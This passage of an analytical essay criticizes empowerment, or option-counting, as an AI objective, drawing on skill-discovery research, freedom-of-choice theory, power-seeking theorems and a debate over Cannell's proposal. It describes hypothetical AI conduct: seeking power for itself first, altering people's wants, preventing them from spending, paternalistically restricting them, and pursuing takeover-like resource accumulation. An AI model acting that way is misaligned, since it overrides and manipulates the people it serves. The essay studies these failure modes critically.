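Here s_0 and s_T are the first and last states of the episode. The constraint prevents the network from just stretching the map, because two points on the map can't be farther apart than the states they stand for. The robot therefore has to change its actual state a great deal to earn much reward. With this constraint, Ant learned to travel in almost every direction.

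In one test, LSD and DIAYN had 100 steps to move a point on a plane to a random goal, with no further training. When goals lay within 10 units of the center along each axis, LSD reached all of them and DIAYN reached 41%. Within 80 units, LSD reached 92% and DIAYN 5%. The comparison partly tests how each method picks a skill for a goal. A version of DIAYN that a designer had restricted to the point's position also reached every goal within 10 units, but only 15% within 80.

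If the skill labels don't average to zero, a robot rewarded for distance can head for the same distant state whatever skill it receives and still collect a reward on average. Park and colleagues prevented this by centering the labels. They also concede that distance between states may mean little when the robot sees only camera images, since two pictures can differ in thousands of pixels and show nearly the same scene.

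Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore replaced distance between states with the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, and only METRA learned diverse ways to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using camera images as input. Methods that try to visit every state failed even in the Ant environment, which didn't use images, because the possible combinations of joint angles, positions and speeds are practically endless and a robot can keep finding new ones while staying in one place.

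Counting steps would help with the panel, since a person can set twenty switches in a minute but needs years to change careers. A maximizer could still get around this with something useless but slow, such as a dial with ten thousand notches that moves one notch per step. The method also uses the shorter of the distances in each direction as the distance between two states. Breaking a vase takes one step and can't be undone, so the method counts the intact and broken states as at most one step apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit worlds where many changes go only one way, and they suggest a distance that depends on direction, which would be essential for protecting options.

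Recent work still reports the original problem. *SCALAR* (2026) notes that these objectives can level off once the second network separates the skills perfectly, often leaving behaviors that differ only in subtle ways. Its method uses a language model to propose skills that suit the task. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists the distances researchers have tried, including steps, difficulty of control and differences in verbal description. It also describes a method that relies on prior knowledge of which changes are desirable. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) teaches skills to control particular variables while disturbing others as little as possible, which assumes that someone has described the world in sensible variables.

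Other methods involve people more directly. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) starts from example motions, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) asks people for feedback. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the idea to language models to try to get usefully different answers to the same question, and combines it with training on problems whose answers a program can check.

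*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) examines five methods built around mutual information and concludes that mutual information mainly sorts behaviors and makes them easy to call up. The structure of the behavior comes from other sources, mostly imitation in one method and explicit rewards for leaping and climbing in another. The paper's own method gets structure from competitive games, because a move that helps to win is unlikely to be a trivial variation.

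This evidence is indirect, because the robots were raising a score for themselves and nobody lost any options when they posed. The experiments do show that an optimizer often finds trivial variety first, even when nobody has built a loophole for it.

### Counting options in the theory of freedom

Economists and philosophers had run into the same problem without any machines. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, leaving aside how good the items are. They proposed three axioms:

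1. Any two menus with a single item offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each sounds harmless. Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks menus by the number of items.

The proof starts with single-item menus, which tie by the first axiom. Two pairs that share an item also tie, because the third axiom lets us add the same item to both sides of a tie between single items. Pairs with nothing in common, such as {a, b} and {c, d}, tie because each shares an item with {b, c}. The same steps work for menus of three, four and so on. A menu of two items ranks above a menu of one by the second axiom, and adding an item to both sides shows that three rank above two, and so on.

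Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it ranks menus of outcomes by count, as the axioms require. Anyone who finds this ranking absurd has to reject one of the axioms, and then has the same reason to reject empowerment as a measure of freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu supplied a counterexample themselves. A person who can travel only by train has no choice, and neither does a person who can travel only in a blue car. If both are also given a red car, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free, though one can now choose between a train and a car and the other only between two colors of car. The third axiom is at fault because it ignores how similar the new option is to the existing ones.

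The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom as well. If we only count options, a choice among three that are "bad", "awful" and "gruesome" gives as much freedom as a choice among three that are "good", "terrific" and "wonderful". Sen concluded that we can't judge how much freedom a menu offers without considering what people have reason to prefer. His objection goes further than the one about the cars, because it applies even when the three awful options are very different from one another.

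The philosopher Charles Taylor (1979), in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*, compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Albania had few traffic lights, while a Londoner had to stop at them many times a day. Most people, even religious ones, would have gone to worship far less often. If we measure freedom by counting prevented acts, Albania might therefore be the freer country. Taylor thought this ridiculous, because worship matters to people in a way that driving through a junction without stopping does not.

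Ian Carter (1999) defends counting in *A Measure of Freedom*. He argues that freedom has value apart from the value of any particular option, partly because we don't know what we will want later. This is also the argument for option value, and it's a good reason to want more options, but it helps much less in deciding what counts as another option. People who don't know which career they will want in ten years can still be fairly sure that they won't care about the panel.

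In *On Preference and Freedom*, Pattanaik and Xu (1998) later proposed a compromise that counts only the options some reasonable person might rank first. This removes the gruesome options from any menu that also has a good one. But it can still count both cars, since a reasonable person who doesn't care about color could rank either first. It also requires someone to decide which preferences are reasonable.

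### Merging, weighting and measuring distance

The most direct fix is to count states as one when the difference between them doesn't matter. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind suggested describing the world as coarsely as possible while still capturing every difference that people care about. If we merge all the settings of the panel, a world with the panel and the eight careers scores 3 bits, as it should, but if we merge everything, every world scores zero.

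The structure of the world doesn't by itself tell us where to stop. Suppose each switch on the panel supplies oxygen to a hospital bed. A model that contains only the switches still has 20 bits. A defender of empowerment can reply that the model should also contain the patients, who can do nothing once they are dead, so the count would reflect the difference. That seems right for oxygen, and probably for food and money, because they affect almost everything else a person can do. The reply works less well for something like a letter from a dead parent, which may matter enormously to one person but opens up almost no further options.

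Weighting states is a less drastic form of merging them. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving each state its own weight in the average and learning the weights from human feedback. The world of careers and switches would need 8,388,608 weights, so in practice they would have to be derived from a few features by a rule.

Nehring and Puppe (2002) provide such a rule in *A Theory of Diversity*. Each option has attributes, each attribute has a weight, and the diversity of a menu is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one of its options has:

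v(menu) = Σ λ(a), over every attribute a that appears in the menu,

where λ(a) is the weight of attribute a. If "car" and "train" each weigh 5 and each color weighs 0.1, two cars of different colors are worth 5.2, and a blue car and a train are worth 10.1. The rule also copes well with the panel. A panel of twenty switches has a million settings but only forty attributes, an "up" and a "down" for each switch. If each career weighs 1 and each switch position 0.01, the panel would need more than 400 switches to outweigh eight careers.

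A plain count is the special case of this formula in which every option is its own attribute and all the weights are equal. Someone who uses the count therefore also judges what matters, and makes the rather odd assumption that every pair of options is equally different.

Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992) instead measures a menu's diversity using the distances between its items. Items are added one at a time, and each new item contributes its distance to the nearest item already in the menu. The menu's diversity is the highest total that any order of adding the items gives. An exact duplicate adds nothing because its distance to the original is zero.

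Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Suppose the careers are 1 apart, so that the second to the eighth add 7 in total, and each setting of the panel is at least 0.0001 from every other. The panel has over a million settings, so together they add at least 105. For the careers to add more, the distance between neighboring settings would have to be below about 0.000007. With so many settings, a rough estimate of these trivial differences isn't good enough. We need to know that the switches don't matter at all, and in that case we might as well merge the settings.

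In the interview, Krakovna said that it is probably impossible to measure an AI system's impact in a way that is both useful and independent of human values, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another safety researcher. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody cares if the water is ordinary, but the loss could be serious if it is some special kind, even though the two spills may be almost identical physically. Krakovna had doubts about this example but accepted the general conclusion.

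If a measure needs human values anyway, one could ask why an AI system shouldn't just learn those values and skip the counting. Krakovna tentatively answered that a separate term for impact might make the system's goals easier for people to inspect. Counting may also require learning less about people. To merge states, we need to know which differences matter to people, but not which option they would choose. It's much easier to learn that careers matter and idle switches don't than to learn which career someone ought to have. So counting still has some advantage over learning everything people want, though a smaller one than its supporters hoped for.

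### A score that stays level

Counting options can miss a loss even when the options are sensible. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this problem when they considered penalizing a robot for reducing empowerment. If one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable, the number of options stays the same, and so does the score. In their example, a robot swaps one object on a conveyor belt for another, and the penalty can be zero even though the first object is gone.

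Trivial options make such substitutions easy. An assistant that closes off four of the eight careers reduces the score from 3 bits to 2. If it then installs a light switch, the four remaining careers and two switch positions combine to make eight outcomes, which brings the score back to 3 bits.

Relative reachability handles this better, because it compares states one by one and counts only the losses. The penalty would include the four lost careers, and the switch would not offset them. But the average still weights every state equally. If the description of the world already includes twenty idle switches, jamming one makes half of all states unreachable, as closing four careers does, so the robot gets the same penalty for either.

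## Options that exist in the measure but that people cannot use

A measure that excluded idle switches and weighted every career properly could still count options that nobody can use, because all three formulas take a maximum, over policies or over distributions on action sequences. They therefore measure what a person could do if they planned perfectly, knew exactly how the world works and never made a mistake.

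Suppose a prisoner doesn't know the six-digit code that opens the cell door, and the door locks permanently after one wrong attempt. The prisoner has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. But some policy types the right six digits, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the open door has a reachability of 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. A second prisoner, in an unlocked cell six steps from the exit, gets the same score. An assistant that maximized reachability would have no reason to tell the first prisoner the code, because the score would stay the same.

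When ignorance is the only obstacle, the measure overstates what a person can achieve by what decision theory calls the expected value of perfect information. This is how much better off the person would be on average if someone told them the missing facts before they chose. Let k stand for those facts, a for the person's action, and u(a, k) for the worth of the result. A perfect planner picks the best action for each k, so its average result is E[max u(a, k)]. The person has to pick one action without knowing k, so their average result is at most max E[u(a, k)], which can never exceed the planner's. The expected value of perfect information is the difference between these two quantities.

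### The encrypted keyboard

A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gave an extreme example of this. An AI that maximizes a person's empowerment could force them to sit at a box that encrypts their keypresses and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person would be "in control" of everything but unable to choose any outcome on purpose, because the encryption would keep them from predicting what a keypress would do.

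Suppose the person presses four keys on a ten-key pad, and the cipher assigns a different future to each of the 10,000 possible sequences. The box scores 4 × log₂ 10 = 13.3 bits, the maximum for four presses. With γ = 1, all 10,000 futures are fully reachable. If the futures have independent worths, uniform between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues' POWER is 0.9999. But whatever the person presses, their chance of getting any particular future is 1 in 10,000, and the expected worth of the result is 0.5, the same as if a machine pressed the keys at random. A menu of eight clearly labeled futures would score only 3 bits, but the person could choose the best one, which would have an expected worth of 0.89.

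Merging trivial states doesn't help here, because the keys change everything, whereas in the keypress recorder they changed nothing that anyone cared about.

The person's subjective empowerment is zero because, as far as they know, any sequence of presses leaves all 10,000 futures equally likely. Maximizing subjective empowerment instead would cause a different problem, since an AI could raise it by persuading people that a dead keyboard works.

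Encryption doesn't raise the objective score by itself. Ten buttons can be wired one-to-one to ten outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, and all of them score 3.32 bits, although only one matches the labels. The commenter's first diagnosis is that most such mappings from actions to futures don't amount to a person deciding the future according to their values. The equal scores alone would make a maximizer indifferent between a usable panel and a scrambled one.

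The commenter's second diagnosis explains why it might prefer the scrambled one. People may want to limit their own power, for example so that they can't destroy the sun with a typo, and such limits lower the score. If the box requires each digit twice as a confirmation, four presses can select only 100 futures, and the score falls from 13.3 bits to 6.6. English has similar redundancy. Claude Shannon estimated in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) that long passages of English carry roughly one bit per letter, while 26 letters and a space could carry 4.75. So a machine that obeys instructions in English and ignores gibberish would score about a fifth as much per keypress as one that assigns a different future to every string.

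*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes a related problem. Some string of characters that anybody could type would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation treats the money as already theirs. The paper proposes counting only the states that an agent could plausibly reach given the limits on its computation. The author adds in the comments that a version for human-level agents would probably have to consider their actual planning ability. That would deal with the box, but it would also replace the simple formula with a model of human thought.

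The author isn't very worried, because any powerful AI will have to solve this problem for itself anyway. I think this reasoning fails when the options belong to somebody else.

An AI that overestimates its own abilities has a reason to correct the error, because its plans fail. But when it overestimates a person's abilities, its score stays high even though that person's plans fail.

The essay also argues more broadly that over a long enough horizon, maximizing empowerment leads to the same plans as pursuing almost any goal. This argument also assumes a perfect planner. For someone who knew the cipher, the box would be among the best things to own.

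*Free to Optimize*, an essay on living by one's own strength, describes what is missing as the ability to understand some of how one's actions relate to their consequences. Scoring high on other measures of information doesn't guarantee this ability. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, 2026) pairs empowerment with plasticity, which is how much an agent changes its actions in response to what it observes. A person who chose keys each morning based on the news could score high on both and still have no idea what the keys did.

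### Options that people don't know about or can't carry out

An option can count toward the score and still be useless for at least four reasons. The person may not know about it, the option may be too complex to carry out, it may last only as long as an AI permits it, or it may appear in the measure only because of an estimation error.

Amartya Sen's distinction between formal freedom and capability helps explain why ignorance and complexity can leave people with options they cannot use. People are formally free to do something if nobody forbids or prevents it, but they have the capability only if they can do it with the money, health and skills they have. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen argued that the food supply in Bengal was not exceptionally low in 1943, when a famine killed around three million people. Many rural laborers starved because their wages no longer bought enough food,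 although nobody had barred them from the market.

Reachability falls somewhere between formal freedom and capability. A reasonably detailed model of the world would reflect the famine, because it would include prices and wages, and no lawful sequence of actions would get food to a laborer without money. But taking the maximum over policies assumes that the person has unlimited knowledge and skill, which are also part of what turns a formal freedom into a capability.

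A field experiment in the United States shows that complexity can keep people from using an option even when they have been told about it. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, worked with tax preparers who offered to help lower-income families complete the application for student aid. Among high school seniors whose families got this help, 36% completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28% of those whose families didn't. Families who received only information about the aid they could get showed no such improvement. A perfect planner needs neither the information nor the help, so reachability would have been the same for all three groups.

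Long procedures are difficult even for people who know every step. If someone gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, they finish 36% of the time. At 90% per step, they finish 12% of the time. A designer can model these mistakes as chance events, which lowers the measured reachability. It's harder to model someone who never finds the route. Extra options can also harm a chooser who makes mistakes, so a redesigned measure may peak at a certain number of options.

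### Options that last only as long as permission

Suppose an AI runs a city's transport, banks and hospitals and grants every reasonable request. The residents can do more than ever before, and they know how to do it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still call them unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's choices. A slave whose kind master never interferes is unfree on this account, because the master could start at any time.

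Pettit (2011) argues in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* that open doors don't make people free if a doorkeeper can close them at will. The comparison of freedom to open doors comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that prisoners can't free themselves just by losing the desire to leave. Pettit argues that by the same reasoning they can't free themselves by flattering the jailer into opening the door.

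The city's score depends on the assumption made about the AI's future behavior. If the AI will keep granting requests, every option counts in full. Under the worst-case assumption, any option the AI could block counts for nothing. A very powerful AI could block nearly every option, so the score would stay near zero whatever the AI did and couldn't guide decisions. A compromise is to use the probability that each option will remain available. If there is a 2% chance each year that the AI will permanently withdraw its permission, an option has a 55% chance of still being available after thirty years.

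Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that something like this compromise already captures what is wrong with domination. They argue that a master reduces a slave's freedom by making interference more likely and by removing combinations of options. For example, the slave may be able to travel or to insult the master, but probably can't do both. Pettit answers that the slave still depends on the master's goodwill even when interference is very unlikely.

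Pettit's worry still matters in practice when an AI computes the score and maximizes it, even if Carter and Kramer are right about the concept. The AI then estimates the probability of interference by predicting its own conduct. If it expects always to let people use the options it controls, it will count those options at full value. Replacing a bridge that anyone can cross with a ferry that the AI operates will not lower the score, and will raise it if the ferry is faster.

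### Options that exist only in the estimate

In a large world, a system can't list every route, so it has to learn to estimate what people can reach. Small error rates matter a great deal because so many states are unreachable. Suppose a person can reach 100 states, a further million are out of reach, and the estimator wrongly marks one in a thousand of those as reachable. It then counts 1,100 reachable states, 1,000 of them errors, and the score is 10.1 bits instead of 6.6.

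A planner that looks for high estimates makes this worse, through regressional Goodhart. If m options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, uniform between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε × (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is a third of ε with two options and 98% of it with a hundred. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) studied the effect in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, using a system that learned to play 49 Atari games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the system's scores fell as its estimates became far too high. Their remedy, using one network to choose an action and another to evaluate it, raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's.

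Estimates of distance have the same weakness as those estimates of future game points. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, trained a network to estimate how many steps separate two camera views in a simulated house, and then searched for the shortest path through remembered views. Such a search tends to choose paths through any two distant rooms that the network mistakenly places side by side. A thousand remembered views form about a million ordered pairs, so one such error in every 100,000 pairs would create about ten false shortcuts. Eysenbach and colleagues combined the predictions of several networks to make the estimates more reliable.

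*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that propose future states to themselves and then try to reach them, even when some of those states are impossible. In one of the test worlds, an agent collects a sword and a shield and can't put either down. An agent that already has the sword may still propose a state in which it doesn't have it, and then plan toward that state.

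The way such agents learn helps explain why they don't notice that some goals are impossible. A common method treats a state the agent happened to reach as though it had been the goal. This produces plenty of training examples, but only of reachable goals, so the estimator never learns to recognize impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator that also trains on the goals the agent itself proposes, including impossible ones. The agents then pursued fewer impossible goals and performed better.

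Collecting more data may not be enough. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* that many of the standard goal-reaching methods they tested still performed poorly on difficult simulated tasks when given up to a billion recorded steps of experience, about a thousand times the usual amount. They attribute this to the long horizon, since each estimate builds on an estimate for a slightly later state and the errors accumulate. Methods that shortened the horizon did much better. This is a problem for the defense of empowerment that relies on long horizons, because the estimates are likely to be least reliable over long horizons.

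The agents in these experiments estimated what they themselves could reach, so they could discover an error by trying to reach something and failing. An assistant that overestimates what a person can reach may never find out, because most people never try most of their options.

### Whose competence to assume

The obvious repair is to replace the perfect planner with the actual person:

R_person(x; y) = E[γᴺ], when this person tries to get from x to y.

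The prisoner without the code now scores about one in a million, and telling them the code raises the score to 0.94. At the encrypted keyboard, each future scores one in 10,000. The assistant therefore has a reason to explain, teach and label things clearly.

But the repair also gives the assistant a reason to restrict people. Suppose an unhurt small child has 10 bits of future options, a bad fall on the stairs would remove 8 of them, and a stair fence would remove 0.2 because the child couldn't use the stairs alone. The original measure assumes a perfect planner, who never falls, so it is higher without the fence. The repaired measure includes the risk of falling, so its expected value is higher with the fence if the chance of a fall without it is above 0.2/8, or 2.5%. For a toddler with a 10% chance of falling, the expected value is 9.8 bits with the fence and 9.2 without it.

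An AI that maximizes a child's empowerment has reason to fence off the stairs only if it predicts what the child will actually do, which requires a model of human limits. Some defenders of empowerment say that the AI doesn't need a model of human irrationality. In their view, it only has to use its own, better knowledge of the world, including the fact that stairs are dangerous, instead of the child's. They make the same point about addictive drugs, since a restriction today may preserve many more options later. But an AI that understood stairs perfectly would also know that there is a safe way down, and a maximum over policies would assume that the child takes it.

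An assistant with such a model could apply the formula to adults as well as toddlers. Adults start businesses, emigrate and marry even though the chance of a bad result is far higher than one in forty. If the model predicts that failure would remove many of their later options, the assistant may calculate that stopping them from taking these risks would leave them better off.

The model is also hard to learn from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and abilities, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the right one. Someone who never takes the train may not want to go anywhere, or may be unable to work the ticket machine. They have the option only in the first case, but an observer sees the same behavior in both.

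Underestimating people can be as harmful as overestimating them. If an assistant wrongly assumes that someone could never qualify as a lawyer, it gives that career a value near zero, so closing it off barely lowers the measure. People's abilities also change, and one reason to keep an option open is that a person may later learn how to use it. A measure could therefore credit people with what they could do after a reasonable amount of time, explanation and practice. Somebody would still have to decide what is reasonable, and the assistant shouldn't get credit for options that depend on teaching it never provides.

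Another commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* suggests making the assistant ask first, so that it offers help that might increase someone's power and leaves them free to refuse. This is probably the best protection against paternalism for adults, and parents can decide for a toddler. It also avoids having to settle exactly how competent each person is. However, it relies on people's answers being their own, and an assistant that could influence what people want could get them to agree to the fence. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that aligning AI with what people intend isn't enough to make it safe, and that people's long-term agency needs protection as well.

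## Hoarding resources to keep options open

An assistant that counted only the options people can really use could still raise the score simply by making people richer. Money, land, energy and free time help with almost anything, so people with more of them can usually do more. But people want resources mainly to use them, and using them lowers the score.

### Why resources and options are nearly the same thing

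Someone with $20,000 can buy everything that someone with $10,000 can, and other things too. As long as money is what limits people's choices, accumulating more of it gives them more options.

Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is the best move for most goals, and a small decision tree shows why. Suppose a man inherits enough for one large purchase. He can buy a boat today from a seller who won't wait, or he can save the money for a year and then choose between a camper van, a degree and a deposit on an apartment. He doesn't mind waiting a year, and his choice is permanent. If we know nothing about his tastes, each of the four is equally likely to be his favorite, so saving is the better move with probability 3/4.

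The proof doesn't need equal odds, because it relies on a swap. If a set of tastes makes buying the boat the best choice, exchanging the worth of the boat and the worth of the van gives a set that makes saving best. The same swap doesn't turn every set that favors saving into one that favors the boat, because a man who wants the degree most will save both before and after it. Buying the boat can therefore never be best for more than half of the possible tastes.

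Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with long horizons will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorem falls far short of showing that a machine would take over the world. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent may likewise not pursue something that would help with most of its goals, and it may want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity. Designers also don't assign goals by shuffling rewards at random. Most reshufflings of a decent person's values would favor something other than helping an old lady, but that gives us no reason to expect the person to mug her.

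His Dreamland example challenges the practice of counting states. Models usually represent being switched off as a single state, which is why the theorem implies that most goals favor avoiding it. Suppose a designer replaces that state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the system can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. The theorem then implies that most goals favor going to Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would realize that all these states are much the same, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either. If the agent wouldn't realize this, we could keep dangerous systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

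Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first than the second. Real choices rarely fit this description, since most rule out some possibilities and open up others. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

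His proof uses an example, shown here with ten possible outcomes. A person can choose a veto, which rules out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely, or a boost, which makes any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Someone who would be happy with all but one outcome should take the veto, which guarantees a good result, because the boost would leave a 1 in 12 chance of the bad one. Someone who would be happy with only one outcome should take the boost, which gives that outcome a 1 in 4 chance, compared with 1 in 9 under the veto.

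A numerical measure has to rank the veto and the boost anyway. Empowerment is 0.15 bits for the veto and 0.13 bits for the boost, so a system that maximized empowerment would give everyone the veto, including people who would be happy with only one outcome.

Tarsney thinks such results predict the most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. They predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and may require an agent to give up other things it wants.

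These arguments concern systems whose goals we don't know. We don't need a theorem to show that a system told to maximize options would keep them open, because that is its goal. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank don't apply, since this system has no other goals to weigh against the money. His point about designers doesn't help either, because here the designers chose the goal on purpose. Dreamland becomes a bigger problem, since it is a larger version of the panel of idle switches, and a system that simply counted states would try to get people into it.

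### Savings that nobody spends

Suppose a family has 100 units of savings that grow by 5% a year. If they never spend anything, they have 432 units after 30 years. If they spend each year's growth, they still have 100 units after 30 years and have spent 150 on vacations, concerts and dinners with friends. A measure that rises with wealth counts the family's final savings but not what they enjoyed along the way. If the number of things the family could do is proportional to their wealth, never spending scores 2.1 bits higher.

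Changing the measure's shape doesn't prevent hoarding. Turner and colleagues' POWER levels off as options increase, so if each unit of wealth provides one independent option, 100 units score 0.990 and 432 units score 0.998. That small difference is enough to favor saving because nothing in the measure favors spending. A unit spent at the end of the first year leaves the family with 4.1 fewer units in year 30.

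Some purchases do raise the score. A family that stopped eating would soon have no options, so buying groceries raises it, as does paying for medicine and probably education. A vacation might also raise it if the family came back able to earn more. Buying something only to enjoy it never raises the score.

The family never spends the money, even after 30 years, because a 30-year horizon normally moves forward by a year every year. When year 30 arrives, the family has 432 units, but the horizon is now year 60, when they could have 1,868.

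### The debate over Cannell's proposal

Jacob Cannell defends maximizing people's options in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, and much of the discussion that followed was about whether anyone would ever get to use them. In a reply to a commenter, he gives a rough formula for his claim that the best long-run plans for power and for other goals coincide:

plan(Σ βᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ plan(Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)) as β approaches 1,

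where wₜ is the state of the world at time t, P measures power, V measures what the person really values, and β is the discount factor. "Plan" stands for choosing the course of action with the highest total. If this holds, an AI that doesn't know V can use P instead.

Cannell concludes that empowerment is about as resistant to Goodhart's law as a proxy can be, since nearly all reasonable goals lead along the same "golden path". He also argues that an AI could lock in a mistake if it planned for the distant future using a detailed model of values, because values change over time and the model's errors grow as the AI looks further ahead. A measure of power doesn't depend on those details.

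He accepts the awkward consequence that an AI that wanted to empower people would begin by empowering itself, much as a selfish AI would, and that the two would therefore be hard to tell apart by what they said or did.

Charlie Steiner objected in a comment on the essay that an AI designed only to make someone powerful would give no weight to what the power is for. It would even oppose their using the power, because that could mean spending it. Steiner also argues that too many of the ways a person's values can change end in the pursuit of power. The AI would favor persuading people, or rewriting them, until they wanted power for its own sake, so a person, a sadist and a paperclip-making machine would all end up the same.

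Cannell replied that the AI would have no incentive to change people's long-term values, since it would be helping them achieve whatever values they had. Cannell added that it would also have to preserve their identities, or it would be empowering somebody else. Steiner answered that identity would then only limit the AI's search, and that the AI would look for the being with the most control that still counted as the same person.

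Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, distinguishes power from the things people would want it for, such as beauty, friendship and fun. An AI that maximized people's power would not want them to "cash in" that power for those things. Cannell imagines an AI that first builds up power for people and then lets them spend it. Byrnes replies that the AI would foresee the spending and could prevent it during the first stage, for example by removing people's desire to spend.

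Byrnes also thinks Goodhart's law applies to the proposal. Friendship, for example, usually makes people more powerful. But a future system of contracts might coordinate people better than trust and friendship, and an AI that was very good at maximizing power would then have a reason to get rid of those feelings.

#### Whether the AI gains by changing what people want

Cannell and his critics are each right about a different version of the measure. Empowerment at a single moment depends on what people could do, whatever they want, so an AI maximizing it gains nothing by changing their wants. But an AI that adds up empowerment over future years has to predict what people will have left, which depends on how much they spend. Talking the family into never spending would raise their wealth in year 30 from 100 to 432, so this AI has a strong incentive to do it.

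Cannell partly concedes this, saying that the AI may have an incentive to change people's discount rate to match its own, but he considers this a small change compared with turning them into paperclip maximizers. In the savings example, that change would be enough to make the family give up every vacation and concert.

When Byrnes raised the possibility of brainwashing in an earlier exchange, Cannell replied that a superhuman AI could produce wealth more effectively than the people it had brainwashed. That may well be true of earning, but the AI would still have an incentive to stop people from spending.

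Cannell also points out that early prototypes, such as Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant, don't try to change what anyone wants. But in the tests he describes, the assistant had no obvious way to influence its leader's goals. It opened doors, moved out of the way and protected the leader in games of tag.

#### What convergence does and doesn't establish

The savings example can also show what happens as people become more patient. Suppose someone values each doubling of a year's spending equally, and multiplies the value of spending by β for each year of delay. If they spend at the start of each year and the rest grows by 5%, a standard result in economics is that they should spend a fraction 1 − β of their wealth every year.

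| Who decides | Share of wealth spent each year | Wealth after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Person with β = 0.95 | 5% | 93 |
| Person with β = 0.99 | 1% | 320 |
| Person with β = 0.999 | 0.1% | 419 |
| AI that maximizes wealth | 0% | 432 |

As β approaches 1, the person's wealth approaches the AI's, which is the convergence Cannell describes. But the very patient person has 419 units because they intend to spend more later, while the AI will never let anyone spend its 432 units. By the person's own standard, never spending is the worst plan. Empowerment is therefore a good proxy for most goals until it is time to use the power, when it becomes a very bad one.

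Few people are that patient. With β = 0.999, the person's yearly spending would take about 82 years to reach 5 units, the amount the family could have been spending since the first year. Cannell accepts that death limits how patient it makes sense to be. He expects a good AI to solve this problem by extending life, probably by uploading people's minds to computers.

He also agrees that a measure of power can replace only the long-term part of what people value, which is why the title includes "almost". One of his suggestions is to match the AI's discount rate to people's, so that it gives up some later options for sooner ones. This can't solve the savings problem by itself, because money spent on a concert lowers the family's wealth at every later date and so lowers the sum of their future options at any discount rate.

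Cannell also suggests having the AI learn what people value in the short term and adding that to its objective, which would give it a reason to let people spend. He argues that short-term values are much easier to learn. This seems plausible for meals and concerts, where people show what they like every day. He adds that many apparent indulgences are really exchanges of one kind of power for another. A deep-sea submarine trip, for example, costs money but provides knowledge and a good story to tell friends. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real sacrifice of future options.

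But many long-term goals use up options. Raising a child takes money, time and freedom of movement for about twenty years. A model of short-term pleasures would miss most of what parents want from it, and a measure of their long-term options would count it mainly as a loss. Cannell names the drive to reproduce as the clearest exception to his claim that human values come from empowerment. He also concedes that convergence fails for someone who wants to die.

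A fixed date is more promising. Cannell suggests building an AI to maximize people's empowerment in 2048, so that it wouldn't care how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the specific problem he raised. The AI would still discourage spending until 2048, and people would have to choose the date well and not keep postponing it. Another commenter says any such cutoff is hard to set, because the AI ignores everything after a date that is too near and stops people from ever spending their money if the date is too far away.

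Cannell is right that most long-term plans begin by gathering resources, and an AI could do that for people for a limited time without knowing what they will want. His claim that empowerment resists Goodhart's law holds only for that period. Learning people's values could extend that period, but the AI would then need to know how much people value using their options compared with keeping them. That knowledge is a large part of what the simple measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

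### Options taken from other people

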